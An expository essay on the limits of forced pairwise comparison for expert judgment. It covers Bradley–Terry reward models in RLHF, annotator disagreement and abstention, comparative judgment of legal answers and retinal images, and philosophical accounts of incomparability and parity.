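# When Pairwise Comparison Is the Wrong Question to Put to an Expert

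## What a forced choice between two answers records

In pairwise comparison, a person looks at two options and says which is better. AI developers use it to train language models toward answers that people prefer, and to measure how often one model's answers beat another's. In its strictest form, the forced choice, the person must pick one of the two. This works well when the person's judgment is a choice between the two options, but an expert's judgment often is not.

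Take a physician who reviews replies that an AI system has drafted to patients' messages. A patient who takes dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mostly through the kidneys, asks how many days before a colonoscopy to stop taking it. Reply A says two days and explains the bleeding risk at length. Reply B says four days, in three plain sentences. The screen asks which reply is better. The physician might think any of these things:

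- Reply A is better.
- The replies are equally good, so that one small improvement, say a clinic phone number at the end of B, would settle the choice.
- The replies cannot be ranked. A teaches the patient more, B is the one the patient is likelier to follow, and a phone number would not settle that.
- Both replies are unsafe, because neither warns that stopping the drug raises the risk of a stroke.
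- It depends on kidney function. Healthy kidneys clear the drug fast enough for A's two days, while weak kidneys call for something nearer B's four, and the message doesn't mention the patient's kidneys.
- The question is outside the physician's competence. A dermatologist may not have managed this drug in years.

A forced choice turns every one of these into an A or a B.

### How the choices train a model

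Each choice becomes a row in a dataset, with the patient's question, the reply the physician picked, and the reply they didn't pick. Developers use many such rows to fit a reward model, which takes a question and a reply and outputs a single number as the reply's score. They then train the AI system to write replies that score highly.

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, averaging three to five seconds per judgment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36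 pairs. The method clearly has some value, since the labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

To evaluate the models, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate each output from 1 to 7 and tick boxes such as "gives harmful advice" and "inappropriate for customer assistant", in addition to collecting preferences. Labelers could therefore record that a response was unacceptable, but the formula that trains the reward model has no term for this. It uses only the prompt, the preferred response and the other response.

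That formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference between two scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two replies. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. To fit the scores, training minimises the average of this loss over all the recorded choices:

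loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives Reply A a score of 2 and Reply B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that physicians will pick A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the next physician picks A and 1.31 if the physician picks B. If the two scores are treated as free numbers, either choice raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the physician cannot lower both. The strength of this correction is 0.27 if the physician picks A and 0.73 if the physician picks B.

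Adding the same constant c to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability or the loss, because the difference (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) is still r(A) − r(B). Scores of −5 and −6 therefore give the same 73% preference for the first option as scores of 2 and 1. The scale has no zero point of its own, so the choices give no reason to read the replies scored 2 and 1 as fit to send and those scored −5 and −6 as unfit.

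Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so developers set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues, who called the position of the rewards "underdetermined", rescaled them to average zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that responses written by the labelers scored zero on average. That zero isn't a quality standard, because the same shift applies to every prompt and an average human-written response may be better or worse than the worst response a physician would accept.

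*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training language models from preferences without a separate reward model, shows that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the amount differs from question to question. The physician only compares two replies to the same question. So if the best reply about dabigatran scores 2 and the best reply about a sprained ankle scores −1, the comparisons give no reason to think that the dabigatran patient got the better advice.

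How much does this matter? For training alone, perhaps very little. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that all these shifted versions of the scores lead to the same trained system. Training normally balances a high score against a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and at the optimum the probability of each reply is proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β),

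where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to every score for a question multiplies every reply's weight by the same factor, and the factor drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Someone who only wants the system to favour better replies over worse ones can do without a zero.

But the probabilities always sum to 1. If every reply the system is likely to write about dabigatran is unsafe, the optimum favors the least unsafe one, and the patient still gets an unsafe reply. A developer who wants the system to withhold replies below some level of quality has to learn that level from another source, such as a question that lets physicians reject both options, or make sure to include "please call the clinic before you stop" among the replies physicians compare.

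Win rates have the same limit. In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the large InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's, but that figure alone is consistent with both models writing mostly good responses or mostly poor ones. The 1-to-7 ratings are meant to show how good the responses were.

### What an even split can mean

Besides the missing zero in the scores, there is a problem in the answers themselves, before anyone fits a model to them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify the information in comparison data as the probability, for each question and each pair of replies, that people prefer one reply to the other. Bradley–Terry training then finds the single set of scores that best matches those probabilities, but the match may be poor. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of such training methods,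 Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences break the model's assumptions, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Even a model that perfectly matches the observed choice probabilities doesn't show where they came from. Suppose half of the physicians pick A and half pick B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal scores, as though everyone found them equally good. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe this family of models as the special case in which any indecision is reduced to noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculated exactly how much is lost in that reduction.

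They suppose that an annotator who looks at a pair privately arrives at one of three responses: +1 for the first option, −1 for the second, and 0 for everything else, be it a tie, a refusal or a sense that the two cannot be ranked. Annotators differ from one another in stable ways. A given annotator has an average lean, m, which is the chance of responding +1 minus the chance of responding −1, and a chance, a, of landing on 0. Three quantities then describe how a population of annotators stands on one question:

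- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m over all annotators. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two options draw equal support.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between annotators. It is 0 when everyone has the same lean, and 1 when half the annotators always favour one option and the other half always favour the other.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the average of a, or the share of responses that are neither +1 nor −1.

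A forced choice does not allow an answer of 0, so Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator who would have answered 0 flips a fair coin. The share of annotators who pick the first option is then (1 + μ)/2. This expression does not depend on τ or α, so forced answers determine μ but not the other two.

They are not open without limit. An annotator who lands on 0 most of the time cannot also lean strongly to one side, and from this constraint the authors derive the exact range of possibilities for a given μ:

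α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70 of 100 physicians pick Reply A and 30 pick Reply B, μ is 0.4. If every physician chose sincerely, α is 0, and τ can be anything from 0, where each physician wavers and picks A 70% of the time, up to 0.84, where 70 firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. The same split could also arise if 60 of the physicians had no preference and flipped a coin, 30 landing on each side, while the other 40 all preferred A. This is the extreme case, with α at 0.6. A result that looks like a solid majority with a dissenting minority could therefore come from a group in which nobody preferred B.

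There is less room for doubt when the vote is more lopsided. At 95 to 5, α can be at most 0.1, and at unanimity both unknowns must be 0. There is most room for doubt at an even split, where three different groups of physicians would produce the same data.

In the first group, every physician chooses an answer without having a stable preference. Each finds A slightly better on one day and B slightly better on another. All three quantities are 0, and the sensible response is to treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

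In the second group, half the physicians always choose A and half always choose B, so τ is 1. Averaging their answers would be a mistake because it would suggest an indifference that no physician holds. The two camps may still share the same values. Saravanan and colleagues caution that persistent disagreement may come from differing interpretations of the task. In the dabigatran question, for example, one camp may be picturing a patient with healthy kidneys and the other a frail patient of eighty-five. If so, the remedy is to supply the missing fact about the patient.

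In the third group, nobody can choose, α is 1, and every recorded preference is a coin flip. Here the developer should ask a different question or have the system hold back.

Collecting more forced answers does not help to tell these groups apart, because they produce identical data. Saravanan and colleagues show that, however many answers it uses, any test to distinguish two of the groups has error rates that add up to 1, which is no better than guessing.

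Ordinary agreement between annotators doesn't rule out much either. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which they considered quite high. Under the fair-coin assumption, two annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. If every pair of responses split its annotators in the same proportion, 27% disagreement would mean that |μ| was about 0.67, a vote of roughly 84 to 16, and α could be as high as a third. If the proportion varied between pairs, α could be higher still. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with a third of the judgments being coin flips, though it isn't evidence that they were.

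### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Two changes to the procedure recover what forced answers leave out. One is to put the same question to the same annotator again. A member of a settled camp gives the same answer both times, whereas someone who wavers, or who flips a coin, changes answer half the time. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a formula:

(disagreement between two different annotators) − (disagreement of one annotator with their own earlier answer) = τ/2.

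If physicians split into two equal camps, different physicians disagree 50% of the time and no physician disagrees with their own earlier answer. The gap between the two rates is 0.5, so τ is 1. If each physician wavers between the answers, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. Both rates are also 50% when nobody can choose and everyone answers at random, so τ can't distinguish this case from wavering.

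The other change is to add an explicit option to abstain, for annotators who will not or cannot choose. The share who abstain is α. This identifies the group in which nobody can choose, but it does not distinguish physicians who waver from physicians split into settled camps, because neither group has any reason to abstain.

| Group of physicians | μ, τ, α | One forced answer each | The same physician asked twice | With an abstention option |
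|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0, 0, 0 | Even split | Half change their answer | Even split, no abstentions |
| Two settled camps | 0, 1, 0 | Even split | Nobody changes their answer | Even split, no abstentions |
| Nobody can choose | 0, 0, 1 | Even split | Half change their answer | Everyone abstains |

No single column of the table distinguishes all three groups, but the last two columns together do. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in general, combining repeated questions with abstention determines all three quantities uniquely, while either alone leaves one undetermined. They propose keeping forced answers as the default and using the other two formats on a smaller subset of questions for calibration.

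These theorems are about a model of annotators, and the accompanying experiments use only computer-generated answers, produced from the same constructions as the proofs. No reward model was trained. In the main simulation, a program had to decide, for each of 360 questions, whether to average out the disagreement, respect it, or ask again. With forced answers alone, it did no better than chance. Repeating questions let it identify the settled camps, and allowing abstention let it identify questions the simulated annotators could not answer. It got all three decisions reliably right only when it had both. These results confirm the algebra but leave open how physicians behave.

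The method also needs far more data than clinical practice usually provides. The simulation used 512 forced answers per question, plus up to 64 of each other kind. With the simulation's settings and a 5% chance of any error, the paper's formal guarantee requires about 20,000 repeated pairs and 81,000 forced answers per question. Bounds of this type are usually very loose, but a hospital that can get three physicians to look at each pair still will not be able to estimate τ for each question. It could hope to estimate an average over many similar questions and learn from that how often its forced answers conceal something.

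Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is that repeated answers are independent. A physician who remembers the pair may repeat an earlier coin flip to be consistent, which would make an undecided physician look like one with a settled preference. The second is that the coin is fair. Suppose half of the physicians can't choose, the other half divide evenly between A and B, and those who can't choose pick the longer reply, A, eight times in ten. A then wins 65 to 35, although the physicians who had a preference were evenly divided. In an appendix, Saravanan and colleagues work through such cases and find that when the direction and strength of the bias are unknown, forced answers no longer determine even μ, so a fair coin is the most favorable assumption for forced choice.

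A single abstention button cannot distinguish a physician who finds the replies equally good from one who cannot rank them. Both add to α, and telling them apart takes separate buttons. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues let contractors prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. A mark of "equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip, so two people who both found the clips equally good had the same effect on the fitted scores as two people who disagreed. The researchers left the pairs that contractors were unable to compare out of the database, so the reward model still gave those clips scores, but the scores did not reflect the contractors' difficulty in comparing them.

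All of these formats can fail to record a physician's judgment that both replies are unsafe. A physician who considers both unsafe, but A somewhat less so, chooses A, gives the same answer a month later, and has no need to abstain. If all the physicians think this way, then μ is 1 and τ and α are both 0, the same values that would come from a group who thought Reply A was ready to send.

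## When comparison is the right question

Comparison loses the zero point of the scale, but it also removes the unwanted difference between strict and lenient judges. Suppose one examiner gives two essays 55 and 60, and a more generous colleague gives them 70 and 75. Both examiners think the second essay is better, even though they give different marks. If each mark is the essay's quality plus the examiner's leniency, subtracting one of an examiner's marks from the other removes the leniency, just as subtracting one reward score from another removes a constant added to both.

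Examiners' marks can vary widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Differences in leniency may not explain the whole gap, since the markers may also have disagreed about which scripts were better.

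In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to build a scale from comparisons alone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. One of the examples is a set of handwriting specimens. Each time a judge looks at a specimen, they form an impression of how good it is, and the impression varies somewhat from one look to the next. The judge prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions scatter in a bell curve around a typical value s for each specimen, then

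P(A judged better than B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. If judges pick A 84% of the time, A lies one σ above B. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve in place of Φ.

Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, another 1927 paper, that the law applies to any quality people perceive as a continuum, even one with no physical measure. Without such a measure, there is no objective test of whether a single judgment is correct, so the percentages that go into the scale are "merely proportions of similar judgments".

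Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, credit Thurstone with the observation that people discriminate between two stimuli more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one. Educational researchers have applied this idea in comparative judgment, a method in which examiners repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of student work. In the studies that Yang and colleagues review, comparative judgment is more reliable than marking essays against criteria, takes less mental effort and can compare well on labor cost. Novices can also be about as reliable as experienced raters when they use it. However, reliable judges may still be wrong, because, as Yang and colleagues warn, high agreement can come from a shared response to surface features that have little to do with quality.

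### Testing comparison on legal work

To test whether comparison finds the better answer, and not just the one people agree on, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from either grading method. Yang and colleagues created one by having the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", for each of 30 legal tasks. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey, and included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favor and drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant. For each answer, the instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to the same level.

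Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then evaluated the answers. On any given task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level against a rubric (an expert-written list of explicit criteria) or compared the three answers in all possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
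| Share of single judgments that favor the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparison did better than rubric scoring on both measures and took about 40% as long. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put the three levels in the intended order on every task, and 0 means no relation on average. For single judgments, chance is 50%, and a tie between two rubric scores counts as half correct.

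The first two rows differ so much because the first pools about 17 judgments of each pair. If each of 17 independent judges is right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, so the near-perfect order comes mostly from pooling. A developer who collects one comparison per pair should expect accuracy closer to 67%, even from experienced lawyers. Any two lawyers agreed on which level was better only 55.3% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the answers.

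Even when averaged across lawyers, rubric scores put any two levels in the right order on only 53% to 60% of tasks. Differences in strictness between lawyers can't explain this, because each lawyer who scored a task scored all three levels, so a strict lawyer lowered all three averages. The criteria themselves are a likelier explanation. Compared criterion by criterion, the higher- and lower-level answers received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Lawyers who saw two answers side by side could detect differences that these rubrics mostly missed, though different rubrics might have caught more of them.

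The time saving also depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, but six make 15. At the median times in the study, comparing every pair of six answers takes about 29 minutes, roughly as long as scoring all six against a rubric. With more than six answers, comparison saves time only if the judges skip some pairs.

### How much of the advantage was length?

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues took pairs that lawyers had already judged and regenerated the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these new comparisons. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

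The researchers interpret the drop with a simple symmetric model. Being longer helps the excellent answer by some amount L, being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and the rest of its advantage, Q, stays unchanged:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

The solution is L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length is associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about 66% of the advantage. This estimate is rough, and everything else could make up anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

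That 66% of the advantage may not all be bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and regenerating the weaker answer at greater length may have improved it. Still, the model predicts a win rate of only 57% when the answers are equally long, not far above the 54.2% from rubric scores. The follow-up did not include rubric scoring, so nobody knows whether comparison would keep its lead if both methods were tested on answers of balanced length.

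Length also makes the results for AI judges hard to interpret. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better by comparison than by rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the higher-level answer in 89.0% of comparisons, against 46.5% with rubric scores, but judging the answers by word count alone would have done better than 89.0%.

The advantage of comparison over rubric scoring also varied with seniority. Among lawyers with four to seven years of experience, comparison had a win rate of 74.3% and rubric scoring 55.5%. Among those with 20 years or more, the figures were 55.7% and 50.6%, the smallest gap of any experience group on this measure. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance. Veterans may also have a different idea of good work, and prefer a short memo that gets to the point over a long one that covers everything. If so, their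 "errors" were disagreements with the researchers' intended order.

There is no way to tell how many of the lawyers had no real preference, because the format allowed no ties. The instructions told them to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss", to get the most information out of every vote. A win rate of 66.9% corresponds to an aggregate preference μ of about 0.34. By Saravanan and colleagues' bound, as many as two-thirds of the answers could then have been coin flips. The lawyers could, however, skip a whole task if it fell outside their expertise, and they skipped one, a summary of a credit agreement, 22% of the times it came up. The comparisons therefore came from lawyers who had at least decided that they could judge the work.

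### Agreeing on the order but not the cut-off

Medical images suit comparison better than legal memos do, since the severity of a disease often runs along a single scale. *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment* (Al-Roubaie, 2026) is a small pilot study of damage to the retina from diabetes. One junior clinician graded 90 photographs on a standard five-grade scale and judged 3,000 pairs of them by which eye was worse. The clinician did both tasks twice. In both rounds of direct grading, the clinician graded all 80 diseased eyes as diseased, but also all ten healthy ones. The results from paired comparison also identified all 80 diseased eyes, and they correctly classified eight of the healthy eyes in the first round and all ten in the second.

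This is weak evidence for comparison in ordinary screening. It rests on one clinician and ten healthy eyes, and each round took 3,000 judgments instead of 90. The clinician also never had to compare two eyes labeled with the same grade of disease in the dataset. Al-Roubaie reports that comparison was more consistent between rounds, but only direct grading's yes-or-no results stayed the same.

The paper also doesn't explain how the cutoff between healthy and diseased eyes was chosen. A ranking doesn't provide one, just as reward scores don't provide a cutoff between safe and unsafe replies.

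Research on another eye disease shows why that line matters. Retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the retinas of premature babies, is a leading cause of childhood blindness. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the vessels become unusually wide and twisted. *SmartPlus* (Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a key factor in deciding whether a baby needs treatment. Images are usually classified as normal, pre-plus or plus.

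In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues asked six experts, each with at least ten years' experience of the disease, to judge 34 images in two ways. When the experts sorted the images into three diagnostic categories, their average agreement was a weighted kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When they compared the images in pairs, the rankings this produced had an average correlation of 0.84 between experts. The experts largely agreed on which babies' vessels looked worse, even though they agreed little on which babies had plus disease.

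These findings are consistent if the experts see the same severity but use different cutoffs for diagnosis. Suppose five images have severities of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a nine-point scale. One expert diagnoses plus disease above 3, and another only above 7.

| Severity of the image | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a cut-off of 3 | No | Plus | Plus | Plus | Plus |
| Expert with a cut-off of 7 | No | No | No | No | Plus |

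The two experts would answer every pairwise comparison identically, so their rankings have a correlation of 1. Yet they give the same diagnosis for only two of the five images. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is 0.4. One expert says "plus" 80% of the time and the other says it 20% of the time, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Kappa is therefore (0.4 − 0.32) / 0.68, or about 0.12.

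The experts in this example disagree only about images that fall between their two cut-offs. Real experts show much the same pattern. In another paper of 2016, also titled *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues had eight experts classify images and found that each expert had a consistent bias, as though each used their own cut-off. Ophthalmology Times reported that eight experts looked at the same 100 images and each found plus disease in anywhere from 6 to 29 of them. Austeng and colleagues tested all 15 ophthalmologists in Norway who decide independently on treatment for the disease. According to The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026), these doctors agreed well on clearly normal eyes and clear plus disease, but less well near the boundaries between categories.

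A cut-off can also move over time while the order barely changes. Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017) compared how experts classified the same 34 images in 2007 and 2016. The two severity rankings had a correlation of 0.94, but 30 of the 34 images received a higher average score in 2016 because the later group diagnosed disease at milder stages. If researchers had collected only comparisons in both years, they would have found almost no change, even though some babies would have received a different diagnosis.

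The contrast between 0.27 and 0.84 overstates the case for comparison, partly because a constant difference between two experts lowers kappa but doesn't affect a correlation. The categories also contained most of the information about order. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found that a ranking based on the experts' average classifications had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. And experts don't always disagree so much about the cut-off. In *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), 34 members of an international classification committee judged a different set of images, and the average kappa was 0.67 and the average correlation 0.88.

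### When a comparison is enough

Comparison worked best in these studies when the items lay along one ordered dimension. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone postulates that every measured attribute has a single dimension. When judges rank landscape pictures by artistic merit, his method assumes that every picture has a place on one continuum, "no matter how much the judges might object". A forced choice will therefore produce a scale whether or not the judges have one in mind.

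Experts who compared retinal vessels separately arrived at similar rankings, which is independent evidence of a shared scale. For the legal answers, the researchers built the scale in by raising or lowering all six qualities together. Nagl objects that real legal answers differ in which issues they address, and that rubrics capture these differences. Yang and colleagues did test answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Comparison again did better than rubric scoring, with win rates of 58% and 45%, but the judge was an AI model, and one answer in every pair still had a higher average level. No lawyer had to choose between a precise but incomplete memo and a complete but imprecise one of similar overall quality.

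The judges also had the facts they needed to answer the question they were asked. The lawyers had the task and its reference documents. The eye specialists had photographs of the retinas, which show how wide and twisted the vessels are, so they could say which of two eyes looked worse without knowing anything else about the babies. Those photographs might not be enough to decide which baby to treat first, because treatment also depends on the stage of the disease.

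Finally, the comparisons worked for tasks that didn't require a threshold. A developer choosing between two versions of a model, or a school awarding a prize for the best essay, needs only a ranking. Nagl calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics "for one question: ordering quality". But comparison doesn't give a student a grade that would still hold in a stronger or weaker class. Nagl points out that even with a perfect correlation, every grade could be three points too high. That error wouldn't affect a ranking, but it could change whether a student passes. Someone who needs a threshold can still start with comparisons and then have experts decide separately which items in the ranking are good enough.

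The dabigatran question from the previous section fails on all three counts because the replies have different strengths, the patient's kidney function is missing, and both replies may be unsafe. But suppose the message states that the patient's kidneys are healthy, a pharmacist has confirmed that both replies give the right number of days and warn about strokes, and the question is which reply the patient will find easier to understand. A choice of A or B then records nearly everything the physician has to say. If physicians still disagree, many of them will be unsure about a small difference in clarity, and averaging their answers is a reasonable way to settle it.

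## What it can mean that neither option is better

Suppose a patient can have an operation or take a drug, and the outcome of each is certain. After the operation the patient will live for eight years, the first three independently and the last five with daily care. On the drug the patient will live for five years, all independently. A physician asked which treatment is better for the patient thinks it over and answers that neither is.

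That answer could mean any of the following:

- Indifference: the two treatments are equally good.
- Incomparability: neither treatment is better, and they are not equally good either.
- Parity: neither is better and they are not equally good, but they still compare, through a fourth relation that the philosopher Ruth Chang calls being "on a par".
- Vagueness: the word "better" is too imprecise to settle the case, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair.
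- Ignorance: one treatment is better, or they are equally good, and the physician doesn't know which.

We can rank two options that lack a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that it can be correct to judge one thing better than another even when it is impossible to measure how much better. An emergency room nurse can put a gunshot wound before a sprained ankle without measuring suffering in units.

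A comparison also has to be made in some respect, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". The operation is better for length of life and the drug is better for independence, so a physician asked only "which is better?" may hesitate because the question does not specify a covering consideration. Here it is how good the rest of the patient's life will be.

### The small-improvement argument

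Philosophers have a standard argument that "neither is better" need not mean "equally good". Joseph Raz gave a well-known version in 1986. Two options bear what Raz called the mark of incommensurability if one can be "improved without thereby becoming better than the other". Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), set the argument out in three premises. For the two treatments they are:

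1. The operation is not better than the drug, and the drug is not better than the operation.
2. An improved operation, which keeps the patient independent for three months longer, is better than the original operation.
3. The improved operation is not better than the drug.

If the original operation and the drug were equally good, the improved operation would be better than the drug, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. This contradicts premise 3, so the original operation and the drug are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

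Premise 2 is safe because the patient still lives for eight years, and the only change is that they spend three months of that time independently instead of in care. Three extra months of life in care would have been a worse example of an improvement, since a patient who dreads dependence might not want them.

The other two premises are harder to establish because both are negative. A physician who can't say that the operation is better has not yet said that it isn't. She may not know whether it is better, or "better" may be too vague to settle the question.

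### If the physician merely doesn't know

Count each year in care as one point, and suppose an independent year is worth somewhere between two and four points to this patient. The totals at the two extremes are:

| | Independent year worth 2 | Independent year worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 11 | 17 |
| Improved operation | 11.25 | 17.75 |
| Drug | 10 | 20 |

If the true value is 2, the operation is better, and if it is 4, the drug is better, with or without the extra three months. A physician who doesn't know the value therefore can't rank the treatments before or after the improvement. A physician who found them incomparable would answer the same way, but here premise 1 is false, because one of the treatments is in fact better. So the small-improvement argument rules out a known tie but not ignorance.

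Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains all such cases. They point out that further study or expert advice will not settle whether hearing matters more than speech. The physician in the example already has every medical fact but may not know how much this patient values independence, which the patient may be able to say. If the patient answers "four times as much as a year in care", the drug is better and the physician was merely ignorant of that.

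But the patient may be just as torn. The ignorance explanation then requires a correct value that neither of them can find. Such a value may exist, but their answers would be the same if it didn't.

Not knowing which option is better needn't prevent a choice, either. A physician who gives even odds to 2 and 4 can average the columns, get 14 for the operation and 15 for the drug, and sensibly recommend the drug without knowing whether it is better. "Which would you choose?" and "which is better?" can therefore have different answers, and a forced choice records only one.

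### If "better" is vague

John Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks the difficulty comes from the vagueness of the word "better". He compares a reddish-purple patch with a band of color that runs from red through orange to yellow. The top of the band is redder than the patch and the bottom is less red, but somewhere in the middle it's unclear which is redder. The treatments can be compared in the same way. Suppose the drug's effects stay fixed while the operation can give anywhere from zero to eight independent years. The operation is clearly better if it gives eight, and the drug is clearly better if the operation gives none, but for some range in between it's hard to say which is better.

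Broome describes two possibilities for that zone. In hard indeterminacy, it is false that the operation is better and also false that the drug is better, while in soft indeterminacy these statements are neither true nor false. Raz's account is of the hard kind. According to *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011), it holds that two things are incomparable only if it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equally good.

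Broome's case against hard indeterminacy begins at the edge of the zone. Nobody can name the exact day of extra independence at which the operation becomes better than the drug, so the edge seems blurred. At a blurred upper edge, it would be false that the drug is better but not quite false that the operation is better. Broome holds that this asymmetry is enough to make the operation better, and calls the rule the collapsing principle. For example, suppose a new suburb of Canberra must be named after the greatest Australian who doesn't have one yet, and the candidates are Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is greater, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe.

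This principle implies that the operation is simply better in every case on the blurred edge. A hard zone would therefore have sharp edges, which Broome finds implausible for a word like "better". He concludes that the whole zone is vague.

If so, premises 1 and 3 are not true, because it is not false that the operation is better. The conclusion also fails under supervaluation, the most widely held theory of vagueness, which counts a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If each value from 2 to 4 is one acceptable way of making "better" precise, then on every one of them either one treatment is better or the two are equal. So it is true that one is better or they are equal, although it isn't true of either treatment that it is the better one.

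However, the collapsing principle has a counterexample. The philosopher Luke Elson likes to take holidays in large countries, and has no preference among large ones or among those that aren't large. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it isn't definite that France is not better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way gives the contradictory result that France is definitely not large. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, Broome accepts that the principle isn't true in every case, but still thinks it may hold for common ones.

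This weakens the claim that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) gives a formal model that contains both vagueness and incomparability. But vagueness can be a good explanation of hard comparisons without the collapsing principle, and Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends it that way.

### Chang's fourth relation

Chang objects that people can settle vagueness by decree. If a man is borderline bald, they can decide to count him as bald, and nothing remains to find out. Suppose a hospital decrees in the same way that an independent year is worth three points. The drug then scores higher, 15 to 14, but the patient can still ask whether it really is the better treatment. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder" in her chapter of the same volume.

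Defenders of vagueness have replied that the question seems open only because the stakes are high or because other people would have decided differently. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the judgment, yet declaring a winner doesn't make that painting more beautiful. This answer is persuasive about the stakes, but it won't convince someone who thinks that, once every feature of the two paintings is known, there is nothing left to be right about.

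In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) uses the small-improvement argument to show that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. She also uses a second argument, the chaining argument, to show that two such things may still be comparable. An operation that leaves the patient no independent years is clearly worse than the drug, so the two are comparable. Suppose the operation is then improved by one day of independence at a time until, after 1,095 days, it gives three independent years. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If that is right, the operation with three independent years is also comparable with the drug. Since it is neither better nor worse than the drug, nor equally good, a fourth relation must hold between them.

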